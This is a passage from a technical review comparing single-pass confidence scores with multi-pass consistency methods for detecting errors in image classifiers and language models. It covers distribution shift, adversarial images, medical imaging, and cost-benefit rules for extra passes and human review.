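Choosing 20% of the answers at random would reach only 20% of the errors. The returns fall quickly after the first two fifths. The system runs about 11 extra passes for every error it reaches in the least confident fifth, compared with 18 in the next fifth and 120 in the most confident one. Running extra passes on only the least confident 20% to 40% of answers is therefore a much better use of a limited budget than running seven passes on every answer.

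The pooled figures don't show how much results differ between tasks. Confidence is lower and errors are more common on VizWiz, so a single threshold for all four datasets partly just selects the VizWiz questions. Accuracy on the most confident 60% of answers, measured separately for each model and dataset, shows what share of errors escalating the other 40% would reach. That share is 86% for LLaVA-Mistral on POPE, but only 43% for LLaVA-Vicuna on HallusionBench, barely above the 40% expected from random selection. On VizWiz, it is between 56% and 57% for all four models. An operator needs a few hundred labelled answers from the actual task to estimate the share there.

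The second stage can also examine an error without catching it. If it corrected every error it examined and introduced no new ones, the overall error rate would fall from 23.4% to 12.6% with 20% of inputs escalated, and to 5.9% with 40%. No real method comes close. On ordinary photographs, for example, mild alterations barely improve error detection over the logit margin alone, so applying them only to doubtful images would waste fewer passes but still gain very little.

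A correction that lowers accuracy when applied to every answer might raise it when applied only to some. In the tests by Prakash and colleagues, the correction matched to each answer's signature fixed 10.0% of wrong answers but made 3.9% of right answers wrong. Because most answers were already right, overall accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.9%. In the least confident fifth, more than half of the answers were wrong, so if the same two rates held there, correcting only that fifth would raise overall accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points.

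The rates may well differ, because an answer the model is unsure of is probably easier to change, whether it is right or wrong. If the fix rate stayed the same but the correction also changed about 12% of the right answers in that fifth to wrong ones, the gain would disappear. The overhead factor would be 2.4 if the correction were counted as an eighth pass.

Prakash and colleagues recommend reserving the full set of passes for uncertain, high-impact or audit-selected examples when speed matters, but they do not test such a system. Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea on text with adaptive sampling, which generates a few answers to every question and more only for the unsettled ones. Unlike the system Prakash and colleagues recommend, it compares several answers in its first stage, so it can detect disagreement that the confidence score of a single answer would not reveal. It also requires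 several passes on every question, which is more than many operators would want to run on the easy ones.

Whatever the confidence threshold, the system never examines errors above it. Escalating the least confident 20% of the 58,440 answers leaves about 7,300 errors unexamined, and escalating 40% leaves about 3,500. Even the most confident 5% of answers include about 50 errors. A better second-stage method can't catch these errors, because the answers never reach that stage.

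Escalating a small random share $r$ of the confident answers as well would at least show how common such errors are. The overhead factor becomes

$$1 + \big(q + r(1-q)\big)(p-1)$$

With $q$ at 20% and $r$ at 1%, it rises from 2.20 to about 2.25. The random checks would examine only about 1% of the confident errors, but if people label the checked answers, the operator can estimate how many errors the threshold misses and notice when that number grows.

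## When the model's confidence is itself misleading

Escalating the least confident answers works only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Damaged images, deliberate attacks and unfamiliar data can all make a model confident in a wrong answer, and a single-pass score may rank errors poorly or even backwards. If disagreement between passes can ever outperform a single-pass score, it should do so in these cases. Kalita and Singh conclude this from the same mathematics that explains why extra passes add so little on ordinary images.

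### How two identical scores can come apart

Their redundancy argument fails when right and wrong predictions with the same logits respond differently to the alterations.

Suppose a classifier gives two photographs the same logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cone, bollard and bin. The first is a clear picture of a cone. The second shows a bollard, but sensor noise raised the "cone" logit. The MSP is 0.84 for both, and because the logits are identical, no other score computed from them can separate the right answer from the wrong one.

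A light blur hardly affects the clear photograph, whose logits become 3.8, 2.1 and 1. The blur removes much of the grain from the second photograph, whose logits become 2.3, 3.5 and 1. Its label changes to "bollard", which exposes the error. The noise had distorted the original logits, and the blur partly reversed this.

This works only if the alteration counteracts the damage. Blurring an already blurred photograph removes little, and raising the contrast doesn't remove grain.

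### Noise, blur and other damage

Kalita and Singh tested the idea on the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-10-C, a public collection of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. With all the damage pooled, the seven-pass consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828 and the MSP had 0.835, so the extra passes still didn't improve error detection overall.

However, the results varied widely with the kind of damage. Under the four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Under blur it was about 0.04 worse, and under weather effects and digital faults it was close to or below the logit margin.

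Adding the consistency measurements to single-pass scores helped most where the networks were most overconfident, meaning where their mean confidence most exceeded their accuracy. Across the 19 kinds of damage, overconfidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the gain. Noise produced an average overconfidence of 0.38. A network with that figure might be 85% confident on average but right only 47% of the time.

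Under noise, a score based on only one altered copy, the blurred one, had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. This score beat the margin by more than the full consistency score did, and it takes two passes instead of seven. Kalita and Singh singled out blur after seeing the results, so the figure may be slightly too high, but an engineer trying to counter noise would also choose blur in advance.

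The gains from the combined score did not transfer to new kinds of damage. Kalita and Singh combined the consistency measurements with the confidence scores by fitting a statistical model on images with known labels. The table shows how much the consistency measurements raised the fitted model's AUROC on noisy images, depending on which images were used for fitting.

| Images used to fit the combined score | Gain in AUROC under noise |
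|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other damage, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Other damage, but no noise | +0.002 |
| Undamaged images only | +0.009 |

Adding the consistency measurements lowered the AUROC by 0.046 when blur was the unfamiliar kind of damage, and by 0.012 when digital faults were. This is probably because a label change is stronger evidence of an error on some images than on others. A change after blurring, for example, is strong evidence on a grainy photograph but weaker evidence on other images, so weights learned from one kind of damage can give misleading results on another.

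The trained combination therefore helps mainly when someone has already noticed the damage and labelled examples of it. That person could also retrain the classifier on those examples or remove the noise before classification, which might prevent errors instead of just flagging them. The score based on blur alone needs no fitted weights, so it may avoid part of the transfer problem, but the system still needs a way to determine when to rely on it.

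Single-pass scores were better at detecting changes in the data. Kalita and Singh set the threshold for a change alarm using some kinds of image damage and tested it on others. The alarm's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on changed and unchanged data, was 0.94 with the MSP and 0.72 with the consistency score. The MSP also gave better estimates of a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled damaged images, with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.124 for the consistency score.

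### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can change an image slightly in a way calculated to make the classifier confident in a wrong answer. A budget of 2/255 means no colour value moves by more than 2 of its 255 steps, which a person would rarely notice. Kalita and Singh predicted in advance that consistency would detect these images better than the MSP, and it did in all 42 runs at each of three budgets.

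The AUROCs below measure how well each score separates attacked images from ordinary ones. Embedding displacement is how far the network's last internal representation moves under the six alterations. The Mahalanobis score measures how far that representation lies from those of the training images, and needs only one pass.

| Score | Passes | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
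| MSP | 1 | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Mahalanobis score | 1 | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency score | 7 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Embedding displacement | 7 | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The MSP's AUROC falls below 0.5 because the attack makes the classifier more confident than it is on ordinary images. Treating very high confidence as suspicious would reverse the ranking and give an AUROC of 0.977 at the largest budget. But this rule would also reject the ordinary images on which the classifier is most reliable, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping the attack at moderate confidence.

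The consistency score detected both tampering and prediction errors. When Kalita and Singh mixed ordinary and attacked images at the smallest budget, the score separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for the MSP.

Much of this advantage comes from comparing seven passes with the wrong single-pass score. The Mahalanobis score matches the consistency score at the middle budget and beats it at the largest. Extra passes are most clearly worthwhile at the smallest budget, where embedding displacement beats the Mahalanobis score by 0.19. Both require access to the network's internal activations.

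An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep the prediction stable under the alterations. When the attacker weighted this goal heavily, predictions on attacked images became more stable than those on ordinary images, and the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.09 or less. But only 6% to 9% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with at least 98% when the attacker ignored the detector.

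A lower weight gave the attacker a better tradeoff between changing the prediction and evading the detector. Between 70% and 86% of attempts changed the prediction, depending on the budget, while the detector's AUROC was only 0.67. Kalita and Singh tested one form of this attack on four networks and do not claim that the detector is secure.

### Unfamiliar and medical images

A classifier that can only label images as animals or vehicles must be wrong about a photograph of a house number. Its confidence is also suspect here, but extra passes didn't help much. The consistency score separated house numbers from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.890 for the MSP. For CIFAR-100 photographs of other kinds of objects, the AUROCs were 0.844 and 0.853.

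Using only the noisy copy raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.910, slightly above the MSP, and required two passes. Kalita and Singh had not predicted this, and the same score was slightly worse than the MSP on CIFAR-100, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

Medical data usually changes in less obvious ways, such as a different scanner or mix of patients. For *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks from different random seeds to tell malignant nodules (lumps) from benign ones. These are full ensembles, unlike the shared networks with several final layers in Kalita and Singh's tests.

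On 5,000 images from the collection they used for training, they measured the error rate among answered images, averaged over all thresholds.

| Score | Networks run per image | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, one network | 1 | 3.2% |
| MSP, average of five networks | 5 | 3.1% |
| Variance of the five probabilities | 5 | 3.6% |
| Mutual information of the five networks | 5 | 4.5% |

Averaging five networks helped very little, and measuring their disagreement gave a worse ranking than one network's maximum softmax probability (MSP). Sadib and colleagues nevertheless used this disagreement, measured as mutual information, to decide which images a radiologist should review, because they wanted to study it as a safeguard.

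The system's calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190 when it was applied, without readjustment, to 614 images from another collection. The share of images sent to a radiologist rose from 31% to 63% under the same rules, and was 84% under stricter ones. The networks did disagree more on the unfamiliar images, so their disagreement served as a warning.

The remaining automatic recommendations were still much less reliable. When the system recommended a needle biopsy, the nodule was malignant 95% of the time in the original collection but only 62% in the new one. Part of this drop comes from the mix of cases, since 71% of the original images showed malignant nodules, compared with 38% of the new ones. Sadib and colleagues compared the scores only on the original collection, so their results don't show whether the MSP would have done better or worse on the new images.

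Wider comparisons of medical classifiers do not favour either approach. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) compared confidence scores on four biomedical tasks under many kinds of shift and found that none reliably prevented unnoticed errors. Kalita and Singh also cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues in which no score was best across all settings.

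Segmentation, in which the model outlines an organ or a tumour instead of naming a class, is an exception. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that agreement between the outlines from an ensemble was the best detector of failures under realistic shifts. This may be because a segmentation model produces a probability for every pixel, so a single confidence score has to combine thousands of them, whereas two outlines can be compared directly. Long text answers pose a similar difficulty.

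### Language models on new questions and prompts

A threshold on a language model's score can stop working when the questions change, even if the score still ranks the answers well. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 scores for this problem in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. For each target, such as catching 80% of wrong answers, they chose a threshold on one set of questions and measured the share of wrong answers it caught on another. The table gives the average difference between the target and the result on trivia questions. An average difference of 0.17 could mean catching 63% of wrong answers instead of 80%.

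| Score | Answers generated | Llama-3-8B, threshold from trivia | Llama-3-8B, threshold from maths | GPT-4o-mini, threshold from trivia | GPT-4o-mini, threshold from maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 1 | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| MARS | 1 | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| LARS, trained on labelled answers | 1 | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.289 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.172 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.142 |
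| Semantic entropy | several | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Deg | several | 0.041 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
| EigV | several | 0.042 | 0.191 | 0.051 | 0.165 |

The number of passes does not explain which thresholds carry over from one subject to another. MARS and semantic entropy did about equally well, although only semantic entropy needs several answers. Deg and EigV, the sampling scores that ranked first in Ou and colleagues' tests, did much worse with a threshold from another subject. So did LARS, the trained score with the best AUROCs in Kang and colleagues' comparison. Stated confidence missed its targets on Llama-3-8B even when the subject stayed the same, perhaps because the model gives so few distinct confidence values that most targets fall between two of them.

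Sampling was more useful when the prompt encouraged overconfidence. When Bakman and colleagues added an instruction to answer firmly and without hesitation, several scores performed worse, especially those based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores based on the similarity of several answers declined less. Typing errors and earlier conversation made little difference to most methods.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' devices, reports a stronger result in favour of sampling. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it was almost useless for ranking answers. Checking five samples against one another raised the AUROC above that of the best single-answer score by 0.194 on trivia and 0.108 on arithmetic.

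On arithmetic, the best single-answer score was response length, with an AUROC of 0.680, while sampling reached about 0.79. The audit looked for signals that need no access to the model's internals. It supports using sampling where stated confidence has failed, but it is probably weak evidence about how sampling compares with good token probabilities.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines the spread of meanings across all the sampled answers with the token probabilities of those answers, and finds that each measure catches failures the other misses. Combining them requires no further generation.

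### Stable errors and their causes

Extra passes can't expose an error whose cause affects every pass equally. For example, the frozen ResNet-18 was often wrong but stable on the retinal scans, and its average consistency score exceeded its accuracy by 0.30.

One cause was that the training and test sets had different proportions of each class. In the training set, 47% of the scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, which are yellow deposits under the retina. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes. The training imbalance biased the network against predicting drusen, and it correctly classified only 12% of the scans that showed them. Its wrong answers for those scans were as stable as its other answers.

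Confidence also became less reliable for detecting errors, but it still did better than the other two measures. On the retinal scans, the MSP had an average AUROC of 0.778 across the four frozen convolutional networks, compared with 0.693 for the consistency score and 0.616 for label stability.

Better training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. After the whole ResNet-18 was retrained on retinal scans, it recognised 33% of the drusen, and the gap between consistency and accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.16. A version trained from scratch on retinal scans alone still had a gap of 0.21, so the ImageNet features of the frozen networks can't be the only cause of the gap.

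If the class frequencies are known, a simple calculation can correct the logits. It adds the logarithm of the ratio between each class's frequency in the new data and its frequency in the training data:

$$z'_j = z_j + \log\frac{\pi_j^{\text{new}}}{\pi_j^{\text{train}}}$$

Suppose a scan has a logit of 3.0 for "normal", 1.5 for "drusen", and much lower logits for the other two classes. The correction subtracts 0.64 from "normal" and adds 1.14 to "drusen", which gives 2.36 and 2.64. The prediction changes to drusen, with a probability of about 57%.

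Kalita and Singh applied this correction to the saved logits of 33 runs, without running the networks again. The average gap between consistency and accuracy fell from 0.264 to 0.162, and the share of drusen that the networks recognised rose from 14% to 53%. No number of altered copies would have achieved this, because the same built-in assumption about which diseases are common affects the result for every copy.

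The correction depends on knowing the new frequencies. When Kalita and Singh estimated them from the unlabelled scans, the gap fell by only 15%, to 0.224. A clinic that assumed the wrong frequencies could introduce new errors. Even with the true frequencies, about 60% of the gap remained, for reasons the experiments don't explain.

To check that class frequencies can cause stable errors, Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10. They removed 98% of the training images of birds and cats, then tested the network on equal numbers of every class. It classified 9% of the birds and cats correctly but gave 82% of their altered copies the same label as the originals. The gap between consistency and accuracy grew from 0.060 to 0.175, and correcting for the class frequencies reduced it to 0.083. The correction removed about 80% of the increase, a much larger share than it could explain on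 the retinal scans.

Missing information can cause a similar problem with text. If a contract defines a "week" as five working days, a model that never sees the definition may give the same wrong deadline every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions of this type and found that neither disagreement across ten samples nor stated confidence helped much in detecting errors. One system's stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.636 and 0.660 on three sets of questions.

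Once the prompt included the definition, the same confidence score flagged the remaining errors well. This doesn't prove that the system's calibration improved, because the definition also changed which questions it got wrong. But as with the retinal scans, adding the missing information helped more than repeating the question.

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main uncertainty methods for language models only cluster a model's outputs and can't establish whether a stable answer is true. That is too broad a criticism of sampling, which catches many errors, but it fits errors that a model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that hidden-state probes also lose accuracy on repeated errors, and lose more when the subject is unfamiliar.

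Running a different model can provide evidence that rerunning the same one cannot. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a model's own samples showed little uncertainty, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. The difference shrank when the model's own samples already varied. But a second model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistake, and it can't supply a definition that neither model has seen.

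## When an extra pass is worth its price

Whether extra passes are worth running depends on how many errors they catch, how much harm a missed error does, and what someone will do with the result.

### The break-even rule

Suppose staff can check only a fixed number of answers. A better detector helps by putting more of the errors among the answers they check. Let $\Delta$ be the number of additional errors caught per example, $L$ the cost of a missed error, $k$ the number of extra passes per example and $c$ the cost of one pass. The extra passes pay when

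$$\Delta L > kc$$

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and staff check 200 of them. They catch 60 errors if they choose which answers to check by a single-pass score, and 70 if they choose by agreement among ten samples. That is 10 more errors caught per 1,000 answers, so $\Delta$ is 0.01. At \$0.01 per pass, the nine extra passes cost \$0.09 per answer, or \$9 for each additional error caught. They are worth their price if a missed error costs more than \$9.

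The table gives this break-even cost of an error for nine extra passes at other prices.

| Cost per pass | One more error caught per 100 answers | One more per 1,000 answers | No more errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$0.0004 | \$0.36 | \$3.60 | never pays |
| \$0.01 | \$9 | \$90 | never pays |
| \$0.10 | \$90 | \$900 | never pays |

The first row is close to the cost of running a small model on rented hardware. If a graphics card rents for \$0.50 an hour, a 2.5-second pass, the average in the HalluPrism experiment, costs \$0.00035. The other rows span the range of costs that *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) gives for asking a reasoning model one question.

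The last column covers the consistency score on ordinary images, which ranks errors less well than the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the three penalties that Prakash and colleagues built from their signature. When a system answers the 80% of questions with the highest scores, 15.7% of those answers are wrong if it uses confidence alone and 15.9% if it uses the best penalty. Over 58,440 answers, the penalty misses roughly 90 more errors despite 352,000 extra passes. Extra passes that don't improve the ranking aren't worth running for that purpose, however little compute they take.

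Even when a method passes this test, the money might be better spent on a better model, which prevents errors instead of flagging them. Zellinger and Thomson compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question, an increase at least as large as most multi-pass methods add. They were still the better choice once an error cost more than \$0.20 (the paper's abstract puts the figure at \$0.01). Newer models have replaced all six, but studies of error detection rarely make this comparison.

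The cost of an error is usually much harder to estimate than the cost of a pass. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson estimate it from malpractice claims, assuming that a doctor faces one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of claims follow a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. About one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 then leads to a claim. With an average payout of \$500,000, each error costs \$333 on average.

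That figure leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so it is closer to the hospital's cost than to society's. It also applies the average payout to every claim, although many claims end without a payout. Such a rough estimate is often good enough, because the break-even costs in the table differ by factors of ten.

### The price of a human check

The break-even rule extends an older result about when a classifier should decline to answer. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes the usual version, in which a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs the most, and a rejection falls in between. The system should reject an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For example, if having a person check a rejected answer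 costs \$5 and an error costs \$100, the system should reject every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule does badly when the probability estimates are far off. A rule stated in money therefore needs calibrated scores, but rescaling a single-pass score can often calibrate it without extra passes.

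Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds them to the rule. If a check costs $h$ and leaves a share $r$ of the checked answers wrong, then checking an answer with probability $q$ of being right is worthwhile only when

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{h}{L}$$

If a check costs \$5 and leaves 5% of answers wrong, and an error costs \$100, the confidence threshold for checking is 0.90. The threshold falls to 0.45 if an error costs \$10. If an error costs \$5, the threshold is below zero, so no answer is worth checking.

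The formula also shows which answers are worth extra passes. At the 0.90 threshold, accepting an answer and checking it both have an expected cost of \$10. Suppose extra passes could divide answers at this threshold into two equal groups, one 98% likely to be right and the other 82%. The system would accept the first group at an expected cost of \$2 per answer and send the second to a person at \$10, for an average of \$6. That saves \$4 per answer, far more than the passes cost.

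If an answer is 99% likely to be right, extra passes that move the estimate to 98.5% or 99.5% save nothing, because the system would accept the answer either way. An answer with a 30% chance of being right should go to a person without further passes. Money for extra passes is therefore best spent on answers near the acceptance threshold, which may be well above the scores of the least confident answers.

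The cost of checking an answer depends on the work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that building GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, cost \$566,296. The estimate covers 44 occupations with 30 tasks each and five expert reviews per task, at 109 minutes per review. That is about \$86 per review, or \$47 per hour. The paper describes the total as a probable lower bound and reports low-to-medium confidence in it. At \$86 per review and \$0.01 per pass, nine extra passes on every answer would pay for themselves if they safely avoided one review in about 950 answers.

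If a person can check the answer to a yes-or-no question about a photograph in ten seconds, the check costs \$0.13 at the same wage, only slightly more than the nine passes. Someone who needs those answers to be right might do better to have a person check all of them.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested a review system, EcoTrust, in an environmental case study. When a missed case cost 5 units, EcoTrust's average cost was 0.275, slightly higher than the 0.268 for full automation. EcoTrust's cost was 19% lower than automation's when a missed case cost 10 units, and 78% lower at 100 units. However, Chow's rule had a lower cost than EcoTrust at the main setting, 0.416 against 0.567.

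The reviewer's quality mattered as much. Without review, accuracy was 92.7%. A simulated reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%, but one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. With the less accurate reviewer, a detector that sent more answers for review could have made the final results worse.

### When a diagnosis leads to a correction

A diagnosis can be worth an extra pass even if it leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as someone acts on it. Its value per example is the share of cases in which it changes the action, multiplied by the average gain from the change. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) ranks answers for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm they would do and what the check costs. When 20% of answers could be checked, this ranking and one based only on risk were nearly tied on exposure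 to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but only because the benchmark assumes which types of error a reviewer can act on.

Prakash and colleagues tested the generic step-by-step prompt against corrections matched to the most prominent number in the signature. The matched corrections were a larger and sharper image, a warning against guessing from common sense, and a request to describe the scene first. By the accuracy formula given earlier, a correction helps only if its fix rate divided by its break rate exceeds $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy before the correction.

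| Setting | No correction | Generic prompt | Matched corrections | Fix/Break needed | Fix/Break, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 settings pooled | 76.6% | 75.7% | 75.9% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, VSR | 87.4% | 76.2% | 87.6% | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna, HallusionBench | 47.7% | 47.9% | 50.4% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-Mistral, VizWiz | 54.9% | 49.7% | 51.8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Overall, not intervening would have used less compute and given more accurate answers. The matched corrections took about eight passes per answer, including the diagnosis, and on VizWiz they lowered accuracy for all four models.

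Prakash and colleagues present Qwen3-VL on VSR as the clearest case for matching. The model got 297 of 340 captions right without help. The generic prompt fixed 8 of its 43 errors but spoiled 46 right answers. The matched corrections fixed 9 and spoiled 8, a net gain of one caption for 2,720 extra passes. Matching avoided nearly all the damage from the generic prompt, but keeping the original answers would have avoided all of it with no extra passes.

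The best result came from LLaVA-Vicuna, a weak model that was right less than half the time on HallusionBench. It therefore had few right answers that matching could turn wrong, and matching added about 26 right answers out of 951. That took about 6,700 extra passes, or about 260 per additional right answer. Each additional right answer cost \$2.60 at \$0.01 per pass, or \$0.09 on the rented card.

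Even there, the matched corrections may have done less damage for reasons other than the diagnosis. Sharpening an image, for example, is a gentler intervention than telling the model to reason step by step. The experiment didn't test applying the same matched correction to every answer, or choosing among the three at random. If one of them works as well when applied to every answer, it needs two passes per answer instead of eight.

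An additional comparison on 6,561 answers doesn't resolve this. Matched corrections were 3.54 points more accurate than the generic prompt (95% confidence interval 2.82 to 4.25), but they did not always beat leaving the answers unchanged. The number of answers is consistent with the combined size of one VizWiz setting, one VSR setting and two HallusionBench settings. The main results already imply nearly the same gain for four such settings where the generic prompt lowered accuracy, so the comparison may add little independent evidence.

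### Live services and high-stakes decisions

In a live service, waiting for extra passes can cost more than computing them. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error might cost about \$1 in an online shop's search engine, and that a minute's delay might cost \$1 in medical note-taking. The table uses these figures and assumes six extra passes, each costing \$0.01 and taking 2.5 seconds. A shop would probably put a higher price on delay than \$1 a minute.

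| Use | Cost of a missed error | Cost of passes and delay | Additional errors to catch per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, passes one after another | \$1 | \$0.31 | 310 |
| Shop, passes in parallel | \$1 | \$0.06 | 60 |
| Diagnosis, passes one after another | \$333 | \$0.31 | 0.9 |

Most models make too few errors for extra passes to be worthwhile under the conditions in the first row. Those in the HalluPrism experiment made only 234 errors per 1,000 answers, so even a perfect detector would not justify the extra passes. Running the passes in parallel removes most of the delay, as *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) points out for majority voting. But the system then has to start the extra passes before the single-pass score is available, so it can't also limit them to doubtful answers.

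A live service may also have nobody to take over a doubtful case, so the system can only withhold its answer. If a wrong answer costs \$1 and no answer costs \$0.40, withholding a wrong answer saves \$0.60 and withholding a right one loses \$0.40. For most live services, a single-pass score is the sensible default, with extra passes only when the service can tolerate a second wait.

High-stakes decisions are the opposite case. At \$333 per error, catching one more error in about 1,100 cases covers both the passes and the delay. Image classifiers make the sum even easier, because their passes cost so little. In the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues, averaging five networks lowered the average error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If the four additional runs cost \$0.00001 each and the difference is real, they pay once an error costs more than about \$0.04. (Training the other four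 networks costs extra.)

Extra passes aren't worth running, however little compute they take, if the method ranks errors worse than a single-pass score does. A clinic that replaced the MSP with the consistency score that Kalita and Singh tested on retinal scans would miss more errors while using more compute. High stakes justify extra compute for small improvements, which makes it more important to check on labelled cases that the improvement exists.

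*READY or Not* (2026) suggests treating human review as part of the system. An organisation sets a reliability target for the model and reviewers together, then picks the cheapest arrangement that meets it. Extra passes would be worth using only if they cost less than meeting the target with a second reviewer, a stronger model or a lower threshold for review.

If a person examines every case anyway, ranking the cases matters less, but a diagnosis could still show the reviewer where to look. For a reviewer paid \$47 an hour, the diagnosis would have to save about five seconds per case to cover six extra passes at \$0.01 each. No experiment has measured whether HalluPrism saves reviewers time. Its most prominent number usually differed from the human diagnosis, so misleading hints might waste more time than good ones save.

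### Periodic audits

An audit aims to describe a model: how often it keeps its answer without the image, say, or how often it contradicts itself about left and right. It doesn't require a verdict on every answer, so a random sample is enough. Reducing POPE and VizWiz, the two largest sets in the HalluPrism experiment, to 1,000 questions each gives

$$4\,(951\cdot 7 + 1000\cdot 7 + 1000\cdot 7 + 340\cdot 8) = 93{,}508$$

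passes instead of 410,440, a saving of 77%. At the measured average speed, that would take about 66 GPU-hours instead of 288.

The loss of precision is small. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ random examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is at most 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples. A measured rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 53%. VSR, with only 340 captions, already has a standard error of up to 2.7 points. An auditor interested in spatial errors would gain more from adding captions there than from running the other 8,000 POPE questions.

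Three of the four models scored between 88.6% and 89.1% on POPE, differences too small to detect with 1,000 questions. Giving every model the same questions reduces the standard error of the difference in accuracy. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the questions, that error is about 1.0 point, compared with up to 2.2 points for separate samples. Even with all 9,000 questions, it would be 0.3 points, so the full set might not distinguish models half a point apart.

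Random sampling also works poorly for rare failures. A sample of 1,000 VizWiz questions would include about 320 unanswerable ones, enough for a standard error of at most 2.8 points, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers would probably appear once or not at all. An auditor looking for such failures should choose examples where they are likely instead of sampling at random.

The number of models can't be reduced in this way, because a profile of three models doesn't describe a fourth. Even with the smaller samples, each model needs 23,377 passes, and a new version needs them again. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that benchmarking has become more expensive overall, even as the price of running models falls, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. It describes this expense as a burden on small academic groups, especially in studies of many models.

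The choice of models can affect an audit's cost more than the number of passes. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, one evaluation cost \$43 with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and \$3,272 with Claude Fable 5, more than 75 times as much. Seven passes would raise these costs to about \$300 and \$22,900.

For agents that work through long tasks, a full multi-pass audit soon becomes impractical. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks in writing advanced mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The 3,069 runs cost \$125,606, or about \$41 each, so running every task seven times would cost roughly \$880,000. Running each model seven times on 50 random tasks would cost about \$129,000, close to the original cost. The standard error of each model's success rate could then be as high as 7 points, which is small enough to reveal a large weakness but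 too large to rank models of similar ability.
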